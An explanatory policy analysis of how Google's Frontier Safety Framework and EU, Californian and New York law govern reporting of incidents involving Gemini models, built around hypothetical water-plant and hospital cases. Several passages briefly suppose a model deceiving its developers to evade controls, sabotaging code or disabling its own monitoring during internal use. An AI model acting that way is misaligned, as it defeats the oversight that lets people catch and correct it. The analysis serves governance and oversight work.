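# Incident reporting for Google's Gemini models: what the Frontier Safety Framework says and what EU, Californian and New York law require

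## What an incident report is and why Google has to file them

An AI incident report is a formal notice from a company to a public authority that something has gone wrong with one of the company's AI models. Aviation and nuclear power have had incident reporting systems for decades, but in AI they are new. The European Union has required incident reports on the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025 and California since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The European rules apply to Google, and both American ones almost certainly do too, because it makes Gemini, the family of general-purpose models behind its chatbot and many of its other products.

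Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini models. On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would keep the newest, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public for the time being. The news agency AFP attributed the decision to safety concerns (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). Two weeks later Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). A company can hold a model back without anything having gone wrong, for example because of a worrying test result, which is not by itself an incident.

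### Incidents, near misses and capability findings

Suppose that before releasing a new Gemini model, Google's testers set it to work on a replica of a water plant's control software, and it breaks in. This is a capability finding, because the testers have learned what the model could do but no real plant has been affected. Some months after release, a criminal persuades the model to plan the same break-in at a real plant, but Google's monitoring flags the account and staff close it before the attack starts. This is a near miss. If the staff act too slowly and the attack poisons a town's water supply, it is an incident.

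California and New York both require developers to report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU defines incidents differently from both states, so the same Gemini event could be reportable under EU law but not under Californian law.

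Incident reports are separate from reports on what a model can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses at length how close the model comes to dangerous skill with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the danger of people losing control of it. California already requires large developers to publish summaries of such assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their own internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Incident reports go to the authority in confidence, and California and New York both exempt them from their public-records laws, so the public will learn much less about what Gemini has done than about what Google thinks it might do.

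### Reporting, sharing and responding

People in the field often use "incident reporting" loosely, for any flow of safety information out of a company. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) is an attempt to distinguish the three terms in its title. The Forum is an industry body whose members, according to the brief, are Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

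In the Forum's scheme, incident response is what the company does internally while an incident is still going on. In the water plant case, Google's security staff would shut the attacker out, then find and repair the weakness in the model's safeguards, perhaps with help from outside technicians and lawyers. Incident reporting comes afterwards, or at least after a defined event has triggered it. The company sends information one way, to an authority, within a fixed time and usually because the law requires it. Information sharing needs no triggering event. Google might warn OpenAI about a new way to defeat safeguards before anyone has used it for harm, and expect similar warnings in return.

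The Forum wants lawmakers to keep voluntary sharing between companies separate from mandatory reporting to regulators. It argues that companies will tell competitors less about a weakness if doing so could oblige them to report it to a regulator. It also argues that if the definition of a reportable incident is too wide, the authority will receive too many reports and miss the serious ones, and if it is vague, companies will interpret it differently and their reports won't be comparable. It concludes that many near misses and early warning signs should be shared through voluntary channels and stay below the threshold for mandatory reports.

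The argument about incentives is sound as far as it goes, but the Forum represents the companies that would have to do the reporting, and its brief omits a drawback of the arrangement it prefers. The sharing agreement that its members signed in March 2025 covers weaknesses in models, threats against them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. So far, only member companies share this information with each other, though the Forum is exploring whether to include government partners. If Google reports a Gemini near miss only through this channel, its competitors will learn of it but no public authority will. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete security improvements at its members, but the brief doesn't describe any of them.

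The document also warns that an office able to receive incident reports may lack the staff or knowledge to act on them. This applies to the laws as much as to the companies. A law can require Google to tell the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) about an incident within days, but the person who receives the notice may not be able to assess it.

### The framework and the three laws

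Google's own rules came before the laws. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes how the company tests its most capable models for severe risks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), thresholds of ability at which a model without safeguards might pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1 added lower Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that would be significant but not severe. The version history on Google DeepMind's website dates the first version to 17 May 2024 and version 3.1 to 17 April 2026. The company commits only to an "aim" of telling governments about problems, and that aim covers only some of them.

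The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for makers of general-purpose models and requires makers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet the duties on systemic risk, which include reporting to the Commission's AI Office.

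California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to Cal OES. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025).

SB 53 also requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework overlaps heavily with this requirement, but Google DeepMind does not state in it that this is the document it uses to comply. If it is, the promises Google made voluntarily in 2024 have become enforceable, and their exact wording matters more. There is also overlap with the European Code. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, based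 its template for company safety frameworks mainly on the Code's safety chapter and secondarily on SB 53, but cautioned that the template might not fully comply with either.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's law, including in its definition of a critical safety incident, but it sets a shorter deadline and requires reports to go to a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (the DFS office). Its duties begin on 1 January 2027. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a condition that a product on general release meets.

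### The thresholds, and Google's place above them

Both state laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much. An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. For recent models, this later training adds a significant amount to the total.

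A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Google meets this test because its parent, Alphabet, takes in more than that in a day. California and New York require every frontier developer to file incident reports, whatever its revenue, but only large developers face civil penalties for failing to do so. The duties to publish a framework and to send in assessments of internal use also apply only to large developers.

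The EU threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk, and its maker must report serious incidents unless it persuades the Commission that the presumption is wrong. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed this threshold by the end of 2028.

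Google announced in July 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice, and the Commission lists it among the signatories. The Act requires every maker of a model with systemic risk to report incidents, whether or not it has signed the Code. By signing, Google accepted what the Code says about how and when to report, and the AI Office will judge Google's reporting against it.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework defines a frontier model by what it can do, roughly as one whose abilities are close to or exceed those of Google's other models, and sets no computing power threshold. A small but very capable Gemini model could therefore be covered by the framework but not by either state law.

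### How much computing went into Gemini

Whether the state laws cover a given Gemini model depends on how many operations were used to train it, which Google has not made public. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, has made estimates for the models released up to about the middle of 2025. It estimates 5.0 × 10^25 operations for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and 1.6 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It judged that training probably passed 10^25 operations for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro, but did not give a figure for either.

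These figures are rough estimates. Epoch AI based the one for 1.5 Pro on the model's benchmark scores, and the one for 1.0 Ultra on both benchmark scores and what is known about the hardware. When Epoch tested the benchmark method on models whose true figures it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put 1.0 Ultra just over the American threshold or 1.5 Pro below the European one.

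The list stops before Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, the models that matter now. There is strong circumstantial evidence that they exceed 10^26 operations. Epoch AI dates the first model above that threshold to February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok-3, and projects about thirty such models by the start of 2027. Google has some of the largest computing resources in the industry, so it would be odd if the model it presents as its best, released twenty months after Grok-3, were not among the thirty. A model's high ability does not prove that its training used that much computing, though, because better training methods let later models get more out of each operation. Epoch AI gave this reason for not estimating a figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores.

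Brookings, the Washington think tank, names Google DeepMind among the five to eight companies that SB 53 covers. The same analysis says that no existing model meets the law's compute threshold, which it puts several orders of magnitude above any current training run. But Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train, which is above the threshold. Brookings's two claims are also hard to reconcile, because a company that has no model above the threshold, and isn't training one meant to cross it, would not be a frontier developer.

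The uncertainty matters for each model separately. One model over the threshold makes Google a frontier developer, but Google must then report only incidents involving models that are themselves over it. If an older, smaller Gemini model still in use caused a disaster, California would encourage Google to report it under SB 53 but not require it to. If Google didn't report it, outsiders could not check whether the model was below the threshold, because they do not know how much compute Google used to train it. The legislature seems to have recognized this problem. It told California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, and to consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Any change would still need a new law.

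### Which company owes the reports

"Google" is a brand, a group of companies and a signatory, and the documents do not specify which legal entity must report incidents. Google DeepMind names none in the framework. The state laws define the developer as the "person" who trained the model, which includes companies. Affiliates count towards the revenue test, but the reporting duty applies only to the developer. This will not matter for most purposes, but it could if one company in the group trained Gemini and another, running a product built on it, learned of an incident first, because California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident.

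A New York filing requirement may clear this up. From 2027, each large frontier developer must file a statement with the DFS office giving its identity and every name it does business under, and the office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

As of 5 December 2026 the three reporting regimes stand as follows.

| Law | Who receives the report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; Commission can enforce since 2 August 2026 |
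| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | DFS office | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

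## How Google's framework handles an incident inside the company

Most of version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework covers decisions Google makes before it releases a model. Its twenty pages mention incidents in four places, each time in passing. To work out how Google would handle an incident, a reader has to combine those mentions with a paragraph on governance (section 4.1) and a passage on notifying governments (section 5.2).

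A useful test is the water plant attack described earlier, in which a criminal uses a released Gemini model to poison a town's supply.

### From the first alarm to a revised risk assessment

Google might hear of the attack from the police or the news, but the framework's own channel is "post-market monitoring", in which Google monitors a model after its release. In section 1.3.2, Google DeepMind writes that the company strives to learn from this monitoring, including as part of its "detection, mitigation, response and/or reporting of incidents". Google uses the lessons to improve its tools, training, policies and response efforts.

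That sentence commits Google only to trying to learn. Reporting is the last item in a list joined by "and/or", so it is optional, and with no recipient specified, a report could go to a manager, a regulator or the public. If Google detected the water plant attack, repaired the safeguard and told nobody, it would still have complied with section 1.3.2.

The sentence also covers only incidents in the framework's risk domains. These are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; large-scale harmful manipulation; and a combined domain for models that could automate AI research or escape human control. The water plant attack is clearly a cyber case. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm would probably fall outside these domains, and Google would deal with it under its other safety policies.

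If Google judges that a model has reached a Tracked Capability Level or a Critical Capability Level (CCL), it applies a mitigation process whose last step covers the period after release (sections 2.1.2 and 3.1.2). In that step, information about incidents, among other things, may prompt Google to revise its safeguards and its residual risk assessment, which estimates the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. For a model at a CCL, it may also prompt Google to revise the safety case, a written argument that the safeguards have reduced severe risk to an acceptable level.

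No such step applies to a model that is below every level. Google deems its risk acceptable because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute much to serious harm. This is common. In the model card for its Gemini 3.5 Audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it described as the most generally capable models at the time, had reached no TCL or CCL. If one of them had helped to poison a water supply that month, little in the framework would have applied beyond the sentence about striving to learn.

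An attack like that would also be good evidence that Google had underestimated the model. The framework lets staff draw on post-market monitoring when they assess a model's abilities, so they could take the attack into account. But the stated grounds for repeating the full assessment are that a new version has gained meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the case for accepting its risk. An incident involving an unchanged model doesn't by itself call for a new assessment.

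Suppose instead that the model had reached the cyber CCL, and that the attack led staff to rewrite its safety case. Google says it will submit material updates to "the appropriate governance function", which might then revise the risk assessment or the safety case. This is the firmest promise in the sequence, but it depends on staff first deciding that an update is needed and that it is material. The promise also covers only safety cases, which Google doesn't require for a model that has reached a TCL but no CCL. A revised risk assessment for that model could therefore stay with the people who wrote it.

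The framework also does not mention withdrawing or restricting a model that is already in use. Google can do this without a clause permitting it, but the framework does not indicate how serious an incident would have to be before someone must consider it.

Some incidents happen before a model is on any market. Google extends the process to "high-risk internal deployments" at the capability levels for AI research and misalignment. In these deployments, employees use a model for work such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If Gemini sabotaged code there, the clause about revising assessments would apply. For misuse, the process covers only external releases. Google currently believes that background checks, access restrictions and similar controls deal adequately with misuse by its own staff. The misuse process would therefore not cover an engineer who used an unreleased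 Gemini model to attack a water plant.

A serious enough incident could lead Google to review the framework itself. Google promises to do so at least once a year, and sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it. Google gives no examples, but the poisoning of a town would seem to qualify.

### Who decides

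The framework covers governance only in Section 4.1, which is three sentences long. Google DeepMind states that the company has a "well-established and comprehensive" internal structure, that it has clearly allocated responsibility for assessing and mitigating risks, and that this includes legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures to ensure appropriate oversight". The section names no committee or job title.

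A member of GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer is favourable overall, particularly about the TCLs and the stronger security standard, but finds the governance section thin. The reviewer wants to know who is responsible for which decisions, how escalation works, who can block a deployment, and what happens when internal teams disagree.

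The criticism is about releasing models, but it applies more strongly to incidents. A model can't be released until somebody approves it, whereas nothing forces a decision after an incident. If Google's security staff think the water plant attack is a matter for the police and its lawyers think a regulator should be told, they can go on disagreeing, and no report leaves the company while they do.

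Under version 2.0 of the framework, bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council would review and approve the response plan whenever a model reached an alert threshold, an early warning that the model may soon reach a CCL. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically check how the company was implementing the framework. Version 3.0 removed the governance section and all three names, and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 brought back a governance section without the names.

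This was a smaller loss than it looks. Version 2.0 introduced the councils with "such as" and joined them with "and/or", so it did not specify which of them would act. Their job was also to respond to test results, not to incidents. Still, a regulator or journalist reading version 2.0 knew which bodies to ask about.

Google still names such bodies in other documents. According to Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, advises on the long-term risks and opportunities of artificial general intelligence. Google's description gives neither body a role in handling incidents.

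### When Google would tell a government

Google DeepMind states an aim of telling governments about a problem only once in the framework, in one sentence of Section 5.2. That sentence has several conditions, each of which narrows the aim.

Section 5.2 applies only if Google has assessed that a model has reached a CCL. Reaching a TCL isn't enough, even though Google defines TCLs by the risk of significant harm. Google makes the assessment itself, and the result may be inconclusive. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a "cannot rule out being at the CCL" category, and Google applies extra safeguards to models in it as a precaution. Google initially could not rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and later concluded that it had not. Read literally, section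 5.2 doesn't apply while Google is unsure, although that is when a government might most want to be told.

The CCL must also pose "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". A released model should never meet this condition if the rest of the framework works, because Google releases a model at a CCL only after finding that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. The condition therefore fits an unreleased model, or a released one whose safeguards proved inadequate. "Overall public safety" is also a high threshold, and an attack that ruined one company or killed a few people in one place might not meet it.

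Even then, Google only "aims" to share information, so it would break no promise if it didn't. The aim also applies only where sharing "will facilitate safety of frontier AI", which Google would again judge for itself. Telling the health authorities about the water plant attack might not meet that condition, because it could save lives in the town without making frontier AI any safer.

Together, these conditions make the trigger a finding about what a model can do, so a laboratory test could set it off even if nobody was hurt. An event can matter only indirectly: the attack might convince Google that the safeguards on a model at the cyber CCL had failed, and section 5.2 would then apply. But the same attack, with the same victims, would not trigger section 5.2 if the model was below the CCL and the criminal supplied the missing expertise.

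The list of what Google might share suits an early warning about a dangerous model better than an incident report. It consists of the model's characteristics, evaluation results and mitigation plans, all subject to confidentiality, security and the protection of proprietary information. It does not include what happened, when it happened, who was harmed or whether the danger is continuing, which are the facts an authority responding to an incident would need first. An early warning could still be more useful than a report filed after the damage.

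The framework's one looser provision, section 1.3.2, says that Google may, where appropriate, engage external actors, including governments, to inform how it develops and deploys its models. This would let Google tell a government about the water plant attack, but Google could do that without the framework.

### How the text changed between versions

The first version had no disclosure commitment. Google DeepMind (2024) said only that it was exploring internal policies on alerting "relevant stakeholder bodies" when, for example, a model met evaluation thresholds, and in some cases on sharing mitigation plans and their results. In version 2.0, the company made this an aim and added the conditions that still apply. Version 3.0 slightly reworded the passage so that Google would share "relevant information" where this helped the "safety of frontier AI" rather than the "development of safe AI".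 Version 3.1 did not change the passage, although the EU's and California's reporting duties had both taken effect by then.

Google's change from exploring a policy of alerting outside bodies to aiming to alert them was progress, but the trigger became harder to meet. Models cross evaluation thresholds well before they are confirmed to be dangerous. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the CCL. The policy Google was considering in 2024 could have led it to alert an outside body about each model, but section 5.2 did not call for an alert about any of them. Governments could still read about the Gemini 3 Pro result because Google published it.

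Google has changed what the framework says about incidents several times. At one level of safeguards in version 1.0, Google DeepMind aimed to keep the number of incidents below a preset amount, which would have required someone to define and count them. Google replaced that scheme in version 2.0 and dropped the target, but wrote that the periodic review of safeguards should draw on misuse incidents, attempted misuse and statistics from its "intelligence, monitoring and escalation processes". In version 3.0, Google did not mention incidents, but wrote that it might revise safety cases and safeguards if post-market monitoring showed this to be necessary. In version 3.1, it mentioned incidents again, as something that may inform such a revision, and added the sentence that contains the word "reporting".

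| Version | Telling governments | Who reviews | Role of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | No commitment; Google is "exploring" policies | No named body | One level of safeguards aims to keep their number below a preset amount |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Google aims to share information if a CCL poses an unmitigated, material risk | Three councils, named as examples | They inform the periodic review of safeguards |
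| 3.0, September 2025 | Same aim, slightly reworded | "Appropriate governance function" | None mentioned |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Same as 3.0 | Same as 3.0, plus a general paragraph on governance | They may lead to revised risk assessments, safety cases and safeguards |

### What a procedure would need

Version 3.1 of the framework lacks a definition, a deadline, a named recipient and a named decision-maker, all of which staff would need to act on an incident.

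The missing definition of "incident" causes the most trouble, because everything else depends on it. The glossary runs to almost three pages and distinguishes four kinds of deployment, but it doesn't include the term. If Google's staff had closed the criminal's account before the water plant was harmed, some of them might have logged an incident and others a routine account closure, and the framework gives them no way to decide which is right. It is equally unclear whether a model that disables its own monitoring during internal work has caused an incident if there is no damage.

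The only fixed interval in the framework is its own yearly review. Google sets no deadline for staff to report an incident to the governance function, or for that function to respond. The recipients described as "appropriate government authorities" could be ministries, regulators or AI safety institutes in any country where Google operates. The framework also does not specify where inside the company an engineer should take a concern.

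Google's summary of the framework suggests that it was not written with these matters in mind. In a post announcing version 3.0, later updated for version 3.1, Google DeepMind (2025) describes the newly detailed risk management process as running "from initial identification to mitigation", and reporting would come after mitigation.

### Google's other ways of catching an incident

Google could still draw on its computer security operation, which is one of the largest in the world and which the framework relies on. Google DeepMind says it protects its models using the Secure AI Framework, a company-wide approach to securing AI systems in which "detection and response" is one of six core elements. For models at the misuse CCLs, Google recommends a standard called Security Level 2+, which may include teams dedicated to insider threats and a search for intruders backed by round-the-clock incident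 response. The framework mentions incident response as a standing capability only here, as an example of a measure that Google may take.

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro similarly lists threat detection and response among the measures that protect the model's parameters from theft, along with a vulnerability reward programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It doesn't explain how findings from either would reach the people responsible for the Frontier Safety Framework. It says only that the launch decision went through "Google's internal decision making processes".

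For misuse by customers, the framework's examples of safeguards include account moderation, user verification, bug bounties, and the detection and repair of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). In the *Progress Report*, Google adds that automated systems and human reviewers look for signs of misuse in its consumer products after launch, drawing on user feedback, usage logs, social media and tips from trusted partners. Google says the purpose is to improve its models and products. The passage doesn't mention misuse by businesses that build on Gemini through Google's cloud services.

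Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, its newest model, has a separate section on post-launch monitoring and account enforcement. That section is less than a page long, in a report of more than ninety pages. A section on "AI control" covers monitoring and prevention.

Different teams would handle different incidents. If a spy stole Gemini's parameters, Google's security staff would presumably take charge, since the spy would have broken into Google's own systems. The water plant case involved no such break-in, and the staff who watch for abusive accounts would probably notice it first. If Gemini deceived its developers during internal research, the researchers might be the only witnesses. The Frontier Safety Framework doesn't explain how these teams pass an incident upward or to whom, although it is the obvious place to do so because it covers all three kinds of danger.

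### The case for keeping the details private

Google may well have a detailed internal procedure, since Section 4.1 refers to existing escalation procedures. There are decent reasons not to publish all of them. An attacker who knew which behaviour set off an alarm, or how long staff usually took to respond, could plan around both. Procedures also change faster than the public framework, which Google has revised every seven to nine months. Google has a legal reason for caution too, because California may be able to enforce every precise promise in the framework.

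The security argument is strong for alarm settings and response tactics, but weak for the details the framework leaves out. A criminal gains nothing from learning that a serious incident must reach a certain committee within a day, or what Google counts as serious. The definitions, deadlines and recipients in the three laws are public. Google published the names of three councils in 2025 and named its Launch Review forum a year later, so it evidently doesn't consider such names secret. The legal worry may explain the vagueness better, but that reason serves Google's interests rather than the public's.

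An outside reviewer could reconcile the two interests by reading the confidential procedure, testing it on a few invented incidents and publishing a verdict without giving away the details. The GovAI paper *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for promising to involve external experts only "as needed", without specifying when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said that it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. The paper also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents on how they meet their legal duties, and tentatively welcomes Google's apparent decision not to do the same. A drawback of that decision is that it leaves the Frontier Safety Framework as the main public document in which Google could explain how it handles incidents.

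## Serious incident reports to the EU's AI Office

Google's framework lets Google decide whether to tell a government about an incident, but EU law requires the company to report serious ones. Under Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Gemini's provider is Google, which develops the model and markets it under its own name.

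Article 55 doesn't specify how many days a company has or what a report should contain. The Code of Practice supplies both.

### The four harms in the definition

*Article 3*, point 49 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of four kinds of harm. The Act does not define "incident" on its own, so whether an event counts depends mostly on the harm.

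One kind of serious incident is a person's death or serious harm to a person's health, and a single victim is enough. The Code counts mental as well as physical health, so a Gemini chatbot that encouraged one teenager to self-harm could cause a serious incident in the EU, even though the case would probably fall outside the risk domains in Google's framework. California and New York define their reportable events much more narrowly.

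The definition also covers a "serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure. The disruption must be both serious and irreversible. If the attack on the water plant stopped supplies for a week before engineers restored them, the disruption would be serious but arguably not irreversible. If somebody drank the water and died, the death would make it a serious incident anyway.

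Breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights also count as serious incidents, and the definition doesn't require the breach itself to be serious. *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*, by the auditing firm BABL AI, mentions recruitment software that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. A hiring tool built on Gemini that did this could cause a serious incident even if it rejected only a few people.

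The remaining harm is serious damage to property or the environment. The Act sets no sum of money above which damage becomes serious.

Neither the definition nor the Code's commitment on incidents limits where the harm must occur. The rights category depends on EU law, so it will mostly concern Europe. But read literally, the definition covers a death in Texas as well as one in France. It is unclear whether the AI Office expects reports about deaths outside the EU.

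### When another company built the product

Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot or a medical tool, whereas Article 55 applies to the company that made the underlying model. Google may therefore have to report incidents in products it did not build. Recital 115, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the Act, says the model's provider should report if the "development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

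Suppose a software company in Lyon builds a hospital triage assistant on Gemini. The assistant ranks a patient with sepsis as non-urgent, a nurse follows the ranking, and the patient dies. The words "directly or indirectly" mean that the nurse's decision does not by itself rule out the assistant as a cause of the death. Whether Gemini contributed is a separate question, because the company might have given it another patient's blood results.

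The Code deals with this uncertainty by setting a low standard of proof. A signatory must report if its model's involvement led to the harm, directly or indirectly, or if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that this happened. Google therefore could not delay reporting the sepsis case until after an inquest.

The standard of proof does not settle how remote a cause may be. If a hospital manager had used Gemini to write a staff rota that left the ward short of nurses, Gemini would have contributed to the death in some sense, but hardly anyone would call that a Gemini incident. The verb "causes" in Recital 115 suggests a closer connection than "indirectly" does, though a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it. Signatories also agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the rota has little to do with those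 risks.

The Lyon company may have its own duty to report under Article 73, which covers "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many uses in areas such as employment. Companies send these reports to national authorities. According to BABL AI, the deadlines are 15 days in general, 10 days for a death, and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The two duties are easy to confuse because these deadlines are similar to the Code's, but a report from the Lyon company would not fulfil Google's duty. The European Commission (2025) stated that its draft guidance on Article 73 does not deal with reports under Article 55, and the law firm Latham & Watkins also treats the duties as separate.

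For now, Google's report might be the only one, because Article 73 may have little practical effect until the main requirements for high-risk systems apply. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed those requirements to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The package entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

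The Omnibus also simplified supervision of Google's own products. According to the digital policy project CADE, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office alone now oversees AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. This includes Gemini's chatbot but not the Lyon company's assistant.

### How Google should find out about incidents

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules on incidents in Commitment 9 of its Safety and Security chapter. It starts with detection, because a provider can report only what it knows. It also gives a reason for preparing in advance: by the time a company learns of an incident, the information that would explain it may be scattered, overwritten or lost.

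Measure 9.1 requires signatories to review outside sources, such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They must also consider monitoring methods including user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, bug bounties, privacy-preserving logs, and checks of known malware for signs of the model's use. A signatory that uses the model in its own products must monitor it there too. Google must therefore monitor Gemini in its own chatbot, where it can see much more than it can when another organisation, such as a hospital, uses the model.

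Google depends heavily on other companies and their users to tell it about incidents involving those companies' products. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, wrote in *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) that signatories must enable outsiders to report incidents "through clear channels". Measure 9.1 is worded more weakly, requiring signatories to help outsiders report to the company or the authorities by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". A company without such a channel could argue that it had nothing to tell them about.

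Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's lifecycle, which under the Code includes development before release. Recital 115 also mentions development. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider could therefore argue that it need not report an incident involving an unreleased model. Because Google signed the Code, it would find this harder to argue than a company that hadn't.

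The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibilities that Google's published framework does not describe. Under Measure 8.1, they must define who is responsible for managing the response to serious incidents, and under Measure 1.1, their safety framework must describe how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. They may publish only a summary of that framework, but they must give the AI Office the unredacted text. The AI Office may therefore know which people or committees at Google handle incidents, even though the public does not.

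### What goes into a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items. The initial report must cover seven of them:

- when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- which model was involved
- what material shows the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
- what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do

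In the water plant case, the last item could be the most urgent. Google might recommend that the authorities warn other waterworks that use the same control software. That would be a better use of the first two days than polishing an account of what Gemini did.

The other two items can follow later. One is an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs, the outputs that contributed to the harm, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern found through the company's monitoring that is probably connected to the incident, such as data on earlier near misses. If Google had already closed ten accounts for planning attacks on water plants, it should tell the AI Office about them at this stage.

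Signatories report to the best of their knowledge and must record what they don't yet know. They may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident.

### When the reports are due

The Code sets four deadlines for the initial report, all of which start when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. That may be well after the harm occurred or the company first heard about it.

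| What the model's involvement led to, or is reasonably likely to have led to | Initial report due within | Listed in Article 3(49)? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | Yes |

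These are probably calendar days, because the Code uses "business days" for other deadlines. Signatories also commit to reporting without undue delay, so a company that has the facts before the deadline should not wait for it. The Code allows later reports in "exceptional circumstances", which it doesn't define.

Suppose the attack on the water plant happens on a Monday and is in the news on Tuesday, and on Thursday Google's staff discover that the attacker used Gemini. All the deadlines are counted from Thursday. If the attack has wrecked the plant beyond repair, the report is due by Saturday. If engineers can restore it, the two-day deadline may not apply, but the attack is still a serious cybersecurity breach and the report is due by the following Tuesday. The Code doesn't specify which deadline governs when several apply, but since each is a maximum, it must be the shortest.

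The deadline's starting point causes a problem when the company learns that its model was involved before it has reason to suspect that the model did harm. Google might know at once that the Lyon assistant ran on Gemini, but learn only three weeks later that its ranking had probably contributed to the patient's death. On a literal reading, the ten-day deadline would have expired before Google had any reason to report. The sensible reading is that the ten days start once Google can reasonably suspect a causal link, but the Code should have made this explicit.

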